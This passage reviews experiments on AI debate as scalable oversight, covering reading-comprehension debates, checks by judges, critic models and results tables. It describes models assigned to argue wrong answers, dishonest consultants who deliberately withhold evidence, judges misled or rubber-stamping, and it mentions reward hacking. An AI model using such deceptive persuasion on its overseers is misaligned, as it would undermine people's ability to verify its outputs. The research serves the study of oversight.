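The earliest of these experiments gave judges the full story but little time to read it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, with up to three quotes of 250 characters each. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story. In some rounds they also saw the quotes for both answers, and in others they saw the quotes and the arguments.

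The results below cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer.

| What the judge had for 90 seconds | Accuracy across the three groups |
|---|---|
| The story | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| The story and the quotes | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| The story, the quotes and the arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

In every group, the quotes raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the quotes helped and that the arguments had no clear effect. When judges also saw the arguments, each extra quote for an answer made them about four points more likely to choose it. This effect can help either side, since a writer defending the wrong answer can also find three genuine passages.

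These writers had argued without seeing the other side's case. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotes, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference wasn't significant, and still wasn't when the researchers paid judges more to abstain if they were unsure. At least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

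Both studies were a demanding test of debate because the judges could search the story themselves and, even without arguments, had quotes chosen by people who had read it and wanted to make the best case for each answer. The results show that arguments added nothing for judges who had those quotes and a quick look at the source. They don't show whether a judge who can't open the story would be better off with a debate than with a single adviser.

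### Judges who could not open the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotes, so the two sides together could reveal about 1.8% of an average story in each round. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice the space for both arguments and quotes.

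Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for the average consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to back up every claim because the judge has no other reason to believe it, whereas in a debate a claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it. If so, the mechanism is the same as in the cat-or-dog game, where the judge can accept the colour of a pixel that nobody disputes. But the study didn't vary the limit on quotes to test this. Judges also chose when to stop, so they may have seen more of the story in consultancies because they stayed unsure for longer.

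A larger allowance of quotes might not have helped much, because debaters revealed an average of only 362 new characters per round out of a possible 500. When judges got a debate wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46% of cases). In a quarter of these cases, the judge had stopped after one round. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, who withheld it deliberately and left the judge to guess what to ask for.

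Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant, with people still judging. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which isn't a significant difference. In debates, GPT-4 revealed only 127 new characters of the story per round, and about a third of what it quoted had already appeared. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human consultants, so debate had little to add.

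The same year, Radhakrishnan tested an automated version with Anthropic's Claude 2 models as both debaters and judge. Each debater gave one speech without seeing the other's, with no limit on quoting. The debaters trained to win, while the judge trained to pick the right answer. On 500 questions that the models hadn't trained on, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

A "blind" judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, was right about 67% of the time, or 17 points above chance. Either the wording of the answers sometimes gave away which was correct, or the model remembered something about the stories, which are old enough to be free online. Debate added about 11 more points by the end of training. Without the blind baseline, all 28 points would have seemed to come from the debate. Radhakrishnan didn't compare debate with consultancy or vary the amount of text that debaters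 could reveal.

### Quotes without arguments, and arguments without quotes

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and compared people and models as judges. Debates lasted three rounds and were limited to 900 words in total. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The results below come from GPT-4-Turbo debaters that drafted 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive.

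| What the judge saw | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | At least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between knowing nothing about the story and reading all of it. Human judges were nearly as accurate as the estimate for people who read the whole story, but that estimate is a lower bound taken from QuALITY. The result still suggests that a good selection of quotes, with arguments about them, can replace most of a story of this length.

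People did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate helped their judges, in contrast with the 2022 experiments, partly because the judges could ask questions, and this result makes that explanation less likely. Their other explanations are that the judges couldn't skim the story and that the debates had no fixed length.

Khan and colleagues also tested judges who saw only quotes, only arguments, or both. This is the most direct evidence on access in these studies of hidden stories, because it compares judges with verified quotes to judges with none. With GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy, and highest with quotes alone. Without quotes, a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily, and adding any prose to the quotes made that debater more persuasive.

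The order is the same as in the first 2022 experiment, where judges also did best with quotes and no arguments. This result differs sharply from the theory of cross-examination, where the judge treats undisputed claims as conceded. The model judge in this experiment didn't follow that rule, and it sometimes accepted unverified quotes despite its instructions. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find debates with arguments more natural to read. They didn't measure how accuracy changes as the number of quotes grows.

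Giving the debaters more rounds, and so more chances to quote, didn't help model judges either. The judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse after that. Khan and colleagues think honest debaters were choosing the wrong passages. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen quotes poorly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26% of the debates they got wrong, the right answer was hard to show with quotes, and in 14% it depended on something the story only implied, such as a character's loneliness, which a short excerpt may not show.

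More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The more persuasive debaters also quoted more verified text and fabricated fewer quotes. This is encouraging, but the companies that built these models had trained them to be honest, and the models sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

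### How much the opponent adds

A judge in a debate sees quotes supporting both answers, whereas a judge in a consultancy sees only the quotes one side chose. Debate could therefore work better just because it provides more balanced evidence, even if the debaters never refuted each other. Arnesen and colleagues tested this explanation with two new kinds of consultancy. They trained small Llama 3 models (8 billion parameters) to persuade a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had adjusted to judge more like a person. The figures are averages over all of training, on 433 questions.

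| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who defends the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Showing the judge a case for each answer accounts for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate. The chance to reply accounts for two points at most, and even those may come from differences in how the researchers trained debaters and consultants. The judge was just as accurate when each side gave one speech, with no replies, as when each gave two. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters weren't meaningfully refuting each other or the judge wasn't benefiting from it. Such small models may be poor at refutation, so replies from a stronger opponent could still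 add more.

Having an opponent made more difference to what the models learned. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, although the researchers never rewarded the debaters for accuracy. After training, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words. Training the consultants to persuade didn't make the judge any more accurate. They quoted 70% less after training, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. Models seem to win against an opponent by showing the judge more of the source, but they can learn other ways to persuade when they have no opponent.

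Arnesen and colleagues also point out that Khan's model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. When half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, a judge that almost always agrees is right only about half the time, so some of debate's 22-point lead in that experiment came from the judge's tendency to agree with consultants. With the adjusted judge, debate's lead over a single consultant was only nine points.

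### Judges with no verified evidence

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They write that without it, a liar could make up another story, as in the proofs about judges with no access to the evidence.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debates about images in which the judge could read text but not see the image. Pairs of models that could see it each gave the judge a description, then argued for two rounds. No software checked the descriptions or the arguments. The questions ranged from simple yes-or-no ones about what an image showed to college-level problems with diagrams.

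Debates took place only when two models disagreed, and each model defended the answer it had already given. On these disputed questions, the four models alone were right 30.7% to 55.0% of the time. Accuracy was 46.5% to 59.9% with consultancy and 58.6% to 60.5% with debate. Debate helped most when one of the models was weak. For the best model, it was only 0.6 points better than consultancy.

A judge that couldn't see the picture therefore did better than the models that could. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because no debater was trying to lie. A model that has misread a chart still describes it as well as it can, but its description may not fit its own answer or may leave out something its opponent describes in detail. The judge was also a larger model built for reasoning, so it may have corrected the debaters' mathematical mistakes without learning more about the picture. The experiment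 shows that a judge without access can catch some honest mistakes, but a debater that deliberately invented a consistent picture would be a much harder test.

### People and models as judges of scientific claims

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported a large experiment in which neither the judges nor the debaters had any source text. The experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, with ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

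People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while those who dealt with a consultant showed no significant change (51.3% to 48.8%). Random guessing after the debate would also have raised accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%, so the 7.6 points by which people finished above chance are more informative than the full gain. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is far below the 88% that Khan's human judges reached with verified quotes, although the two tasks are too different for quotes to be the only explanation.

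Judges' confident verdicts were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75 out of 100 confidence. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, was right 65.3% of the time. People's accuracy barely changed when they gave another verdict after discussing the debate in a group, where nobody had further evidence to contribute.

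The results for models were more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models shown here, only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The researchers also instructed models to start from a true or a false view of each topic, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by about ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, but did little for the other commercial models.

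The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. The models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information and could still mislead them. As in the Berlin Wall example, a model could know the answer without seeing the source text.

The human judges had no such knowledge and no way to check a claim, but their accuracy still rose. Perhaps the true statements fit better with other things the judges knew, or Claude Opus 4.5 argued less well for the false ones. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary access. A version that let half the judges see verified excerpts from scientific papers would show how much evidence adds to accuracy.

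### Does hiding a text imitate a cleverer AI?

Most of these experiments simulate a capability gap by hiding information, which Shah and colleagues object to. Michael's judges could reason as well as the debaters, and Khan's model judge was as capable as its debaters. Radhakrishnan expects gaps in ability to matter more in the long run than gaps in information, and Arnesen and colleagues warn that hiding a text may be a poor substitute for a difference in reasoning.

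This objection matters less if the aim is to learn about access. When a judge who can't read the story does worse than an equally capable one who can, poor reasoning can't explain the difference. Khan's model judge was right 92.5% of the time with the whole story and 76% of the time with a debate, so it lost about 17 points by relying on the debaters' selection and arguments. If the judge had also been worse at reasoning than the debaters, we couldn't tell which weakness caused the errors. Michael and colleagues add that hiding the story forces judges to rely on the debaters, as people would have to when a system knows far more than they do.

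Short stories are an easy case, even if the test is only of how debate works when the judge lacks facts. A debater can often settle a question about a story with a few sentences, and both debaters have read the whole source. Khan and colleagues leave open how well debate would work for a scientific question that depends on many published papers.

Some knowledge can't be supported by quoting a passage. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness from having seen thousands of patients, without being able to name a single fact that identifies it. Michael and colleagues expect that AI systems may hold a lot of such knowledge, drawn from patterns across many examples. A judge who sees only verified quotes could not check claims based on it, however many quotes the rules allowed.

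## An experiment that varies the number of checks

The 2026 forum experiment on limited verification, the source of the blockade debate, gave judges a fixed number of facts to look up and varied that number. It found that one or two checks made the judges worse. None of the experiments with hidden stories varied the number of checks in this way.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three invented continents, with their governments, histories and unresolved problems. The experimenter then generated 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Answering a question required combining several facts and left some uncertainty.

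Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, debated every question three times, for a total of 318 debates. Both debaters had the description, and each made three statements. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It read the transcript but not the description, and could then ask a fixed number of questions about whether the description supported a particular assertion. Another copy of the 70B model, which had the description, was supposed to answer "yes", "no" (if the description contradicted the assertion) or "not addressed". Each answer counts as one check, although the model that gave it could make mistakes.

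| Checks allowed | Liar's win rate, 70B judge | Liar's win rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

### How the checks misled the judges

The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and was told "no". In one debate, the judge asked whether an institution called the Directorate had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text says that the Directorate paid and doesn't mention any dispute. The right answer was "not addressed", but the judge received a "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar.

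In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the liar. The blockade debate shows how this could happen. The liar says that the blockade forced one country to start smelting iron, and a judge who asked about this should get a "yes". The honest debater says the same thing but argues that the new industry made the country stronger, so the "yes" isn't evidence for either side. A careless judge may still trust the liar more after confirming one of its statements.

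Other research has found similar mistakes. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) uses the term "narrative overfitting" for a model's tendency to combine accurate posts into a conclusion they don't support. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report in *Confirmation Bias* that people also became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

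### How far to trust the figures

The 318 debates aren't independent tests, because there are only 106 questions and three worlds. The liars' six wins against the larger judge with no checks could all have come from two badly written questions. If the three debates on each question always ended the same way, there would in effect be only 106 results, and the margin of error on the 9.4% figure would grow from about three percentage points to nearly six. Comparisons between budgets are more reliable, because the judge read the same transcripts each time. But the smaller judge got only nine more of the 318 debates wrong with one check than with none, which could be chance.

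The perfect score with 20 checks is weak evidence, and it can't show that 20 checks are better than none. If liars' true win rate were 5.3%, the rate observed with five checks, they would still lose all 39 debates about 12% of the time. If it were 1.9%, the rate observed with no checks, they would lose all 39 nearly half the time.

The post also doesn't report how often the judge would have picked the right answer without reading a debate. A machine wrote the wrong answers, and some may sound wrong on their own, so the debates may have done little to bring the error rate down to 1.9%.

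The debaters were not trained to win. A trained liar might fool the judge more often when there are no checks, so the checks would have more mistakes to correct. It might also learn to fill its speeches with true statements for the judge to confirm, which would make the checks more harmful. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains its debaters, but neither they nor the judge can search, run code or use a calculator. Instead, the judge follows a strict rule for claims it can't look up. If a debater relies on an advanced mathematical result without proving it, the judge counts the solution as wrong, because the debater might have made the result up.

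The most serious problems were two bugs in the code. Maiorino describes them in *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*, a series of progress reports on a follow-up project with the original experimenter. The program had recorded every "not addressed" as "no" and had garbled practically every question before sending it. The first bug may explain the answer about the Directorate. Maiorino and the experimenter retracted their conclusions about why the checks had hurt. Both kinds of mistake are still plausible, but the judges who produced the 60% and 80% figures were receiving bad answers.

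### What remained after the repairs

The harm became smaller in the follow-ups but didn't disappear.

| Test | Checks allowed | Rise in the judge's error rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, reanalysed | A few | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Same debates, bugs fixed | A few | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| New debates, same worlds | 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| Those new debates, two judges | 1 | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
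| New worlds, mostly stronger models | 1 | 0.77 | 0.43 to 1.10 |

In the second test, the collaborators also put the bugs back and found that the bugs accounted for roughly half of the original effect. The improvement at larger budgets didn't reappear. Dummy turns that gave the judge no information raised its error rate by 1.6 points, so part of the harm seems to come from prolonging the conversation. Much of the harm went away when the judge saw the same questions and answers as a neutral table in a fresh conversation. Maiorino suspects that the conversational format matters, or that judges become committed to the questions they have already asked.

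Another flaw in the original debates was that each debater knew the opponent's case in advance. The third test fixed this, but the right answer stayed on the same side each time a debate was judged, when it should have switched. Satoshi Kawasaki, in a comment on *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*, reports that two checks raised the error rate by 1.4 points when the right answer was on one side and by 7.7 points when it was on the other. Kawasaki calculates that the average rise would still be between 2.1 and 5.9 points if swapping sides changed the effect by the same amount in every debate. If the change varied a lot between debates, the average could be closer to zero.

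The final test used 1,070 questions about new worlds and seven judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued for the right answers, and the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 argued for the wrong ones. The collaborators chose this unequal pairing after the planned version produced too few mistakes to study. Judges were wrong 4.34% of the time with no checks, 5.11% with one and 4.29% with six. The rise with two checks was too small to distinguish from zero.

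One extra mistake in about 130 verdicts is a small effect, and it may not be real. A filter was supposed to block questions that simply asked for the answer, but about one in ten of the questions it let through broke or possibly broke that rule. Maiorino calculates that the effect would disappear if bad questions had changed the verdict in about 0.25% of sessions, and calls the effect "suggestive, not settled".

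Maiorino concludes that the harm is small for strong judges and appears mostly in weaker ones. The evidence is mixed. In the fourth test, one check raised the error rate by 5.3 points for Qwen3.8, by far the larger of the two judges, and by a statistically insignificant 2.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The final test changed the worlds, the debaters and the model that answered the questions as well as the judges, so the smaller effect may not be due to better judges.

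The final test also shows that the judges gained little from choosing their own checks. Judges who had only the world's description were wrong 0.59% of the time, so the description could have prevented most of the mistakes. Yet asking six questions about it barely changed the error rate. The filter may have blocked some useful questions, but the judges evidently didn't find the facts they needed.

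### Why free information can hurt

A judge that weighs every result correctly can't do worse on average with a free check than without one, because it can always ignore the result. This assumes that the check doesn't change how the debaters behave. It couldn't in the original experiment, which used the same finished debates at every budget. The harm must therefore come from how the judges used the answers, or from the act of asking.

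Suppose a judge is 98% sure that Alice is right, and the verdict depends on one of her claims. The judge asks a model whether the claim is true. The model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and it answers "no". That answer is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds in Alice's favour fall from 49 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1, so the judge should still be 84% sure that she is right and rule for her. A judge who always follows the model's answer will be wrong 10% of the time instead of 2%.

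Obeying the check helps a judge only if the check is wrong less often than the judge was without it. For the larger judge in the original experiment, the check had to point to the wrong side in fewer than 1.9% of debates. Few language models could meet that standard on loosely worded questions about a text, even with working code. The smaller judge was wrong 18.6% of the time, so a check with a 10% error rate would have helped that judge if the check had been about a decisive fact.

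An irrelevant check is harmful in a different way. If the answer would be "yes" whichever side was right, it should leave the judge's odds unchanged. A judge may still count that "yes" as a point for the liar, and even a perfectly accurate lookup wouldn't prevent this mistake.

More checks don't necessarily solve the problem, because a review can have too many as well as too few. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who reviews one model's answer, and finds that each added check makes the person less likely to accept a false answer but also less likely to accept a true one. Suppose an answer must pass every check, and each check rejects 30% of false answers and 2% of true ones. With five checks, 17% of false answers and 90% of true ones pass. With 20, almost no false answers pass, but a third of the true ones are rejected too.

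### Who chooses the check

In the proofs, an opponent who knows the evidence points to the claim the judge should check, but in these experiments the judge had to choose without having seen the text. The judge's choice, like a random spot check, will usually miss a single false claim. Most answers will confirm true statements, including many made by the liar.

Pointing to a false claim would work only if there were one. In the blockade debate, the two sides mostly disagree about how much each fact matters, which a lookup can't settle. The experiment's questions also had no exact rule for combining facts, which cross-examination requires, so one check might not have been enough even with an ideal opponent.

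In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a critic that examines another model's solution and can point the judge to something concrete to test, such as an input that makes a program fail. The critic may also agree with the solution, so it isn't a strict opponent. Across three pairs of models, the judge's recall, meaning the share of cases it identified correctly, was 78% to 90% when the critic was right and 47% to 56% when the critic was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they also report that the weaker judges checked solutions much less often after hearing from a critic, which matters because pointing out a mistake helps only if the judge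 checks it.

Other recent studies give tools or sources to the debaters but not to the judge. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), debaters search for documents as they argue. If they still disagree at the end, the judge sees the debate and automatic scores for the faithfulness and relevance of the debaters' answers, but can't search. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 can question debaters who have reference sources. These questions aren't checks, because the replies are part of the transcript and may be false.

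In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to some of the models that argued about school mathematics problems, but not to the judge. Honesty had less of an advantage when the judge talked with a lone consultant than when the judge answered alone or read a single argument without replying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. The test was small, with 100 questions and one judge model, but the result fits with the harm from dummy turns.

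### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would keep the debates fixed and change one part of the checking process at a time. The worlds would need a list of exact facts so that software could answer the judge's checks without mistakes.

| Possible cause of the harm | Change to make | Result if this cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to the judge's questions | Use exact lookups, then add errors at known rates | Harm grows with the error rate |
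| Poor choice of questions | Let each debater pick one of the other's claims for checking | Harm shrinks or turns into a benefit |
| Poor weighing of results | Use a formula to combine the judge's earlier confidence with the answers | The formula does better than the judge |
| Extra conversation | Add dummy turns with no information | Dummy turns do similar harm |

The follow-ups have tested dummy turns and the effect of the two bugs, but the judge still chose the questions. A version in which the debaters choose them would be the closest test of the proofs. It should include both questions that one fact can settle and questions like the one about the blockade, because the proofs predict a large benefit only for the first kind.

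The experiment could also train its judges to weigh the evidence well, as in *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the August 2026 image study. If the same checks helped a trained judge but hurt an untrained one, the harm would come from how the untrained judge weighed the evidence.

Every condition needs a version without a debate, and the right answer should appear equally often on each side. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, the experiment would need about 3,800 independent questions per condition if the conditions don't share questions. Reusing the same debates in every condition would reduce that number, but repeating a debate on the same question adds much less information than writing a new question.

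## Experiments in which the judge can see all the evidence

When the judge in the ledger dispute holds all 1,024 invoices, debate helps only if it makes up for the judge's lack of skill, time or attention. Many real disputes are like this. A person may have every line of an AI-written program and still not know whether it works.

In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared debates in which the judge could see all the evidence with debates in which it couldn't. The researchers sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. For three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a difficult science question. For the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These sets covered school mathematics, logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions, the same science questions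 without the explanations, and college problems with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though only the last could judge questions with images.

On questions about a hidden text, all four judges did best when they could read the text and answer alone. Three of them did better with a debate than with a consultant or with only the question. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, gained nothing from the debate but did benefit from reading the text. In Khan's earlier experiment, reading the story added 44.5 points to the model judge's accuracy, and a debate about it added 28 points.

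Without a hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text-only questions |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

On the questions with images, the difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.11). The researchers give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped those two judges little or not at all. Debate beat consultancy, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge could have avoided much of the harm by ignoring the consultant.

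The researchers also tested a model arguing for the answer it believed. A consultant, which argues without an opponent, convinced judges about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When the model faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. The model chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions, so each percentage point of accuracy that judges lost on its right answers cancelled out more than five points gained on its wrong ones. Debate therefore did not improve overall accuracy. It may still provide better rewards for training, because a model learns to repeat wrong answers when the judge accepts them.

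### Having the evidence and checking it

The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Each puzzle states all the rules needed to answer it, and the wrong answer is a correct chain of reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped. In 11 of the 12, the judge itself had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw. In the ledger dispute, this would be like the judge ruling for Alice even though Bob had named line 613 and invoice 613 was on the judge's desk.

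A judge can have evidence available without checking it. To check evidence, the judge must look at it and compare it with a claim. An access budget limits the number of checks but doesn't guarantee that the judge makes any. Parrish's readers had a whole story available but only 90 seconds to read it, so they could check far less evidence than they had. The review procedure in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts only passed checks towards accepting an answer, so a persuasive explanation cannot replace a passed check.

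A debater can get a judge to check the available evidence by saying where to look. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested this with judges that could see the whole problem and a proposed solution. One model, the proposer, wrote the solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike in the 2024 experiments, neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

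One of the problems asks for a program that builds a tree, a network of points branching out from a root. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to a given number, s. With n points, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below n. The judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found nothing wrong and accepted the program.

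When there was a critic, it told the judge about the true minimum and gave the example n = 3, s = 3. No such tree exists, because a tree with three points has a total of at least 5, but the program would try to build one. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the example and rejected the program. It could have run this check without the critic, but had not done so.

### What one critique adds

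The May paper covers 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues later added olympiad mathematics in their companion post. Their main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that accepted every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378.

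| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
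| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both puzzle rows, the first code row and the first two mathematics rows. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the puzzle rows and the first code row, judges who saw one critique and judges who saw the full debate reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

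Debate compares less favourably with showing the judge the solution alone. For gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge scored 0.682 with a consultant and 0.746 with debate, but 0.750 with only the solution. Most of debate's gain there came from undoing the harm done by a consultant who persuaded the judge to agree. Full debate scores about five points or more above the solution alone in four rows, and at most one point above it in the others.

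A commenter on the companion post objected that macro-F1 favours debate, because it rewards judges for giving a balanced mix of verdicts and consultants push judges towards "correct". Elasky and colleagues replied with accuracy figures, which showed debate ahead of consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful rows. Debate's advantage therefore isn't an artefact of macro-F1, but macro-F1 can make it look much larger than it is. For the stronger Qwen pair on mathematics, debate led by 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 in accuracy.

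Extra text doesn't explain the improvement. On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried two consultants who each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's. Using two consultants instead of one made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score from 0.694 to 0.638.

### When the judge doesn't follow the pointer

Elasky and colleagues describe one of the failed code debates, in which the proposer's program gave the right result for every input except zero and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of test cases, including one for zero, and wrote that the program handled zero separately, but the program contained no such rule. The judge rejected the critic's objection with high confidence, although tracing a few lines of code would have shown that the critic was right.

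Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts on code and puzzles to measure how often the judge had itself worked through the solution.

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
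| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the last two rows, where debate failed, the judges mostly stopped doing their own checks once a critic had spoken. They summarised and weighed the critique as an opinion instead of testing it. Their scores hardly fell, because the critics in those rows were about as good at spotting wrong solutions as the judges were alone.

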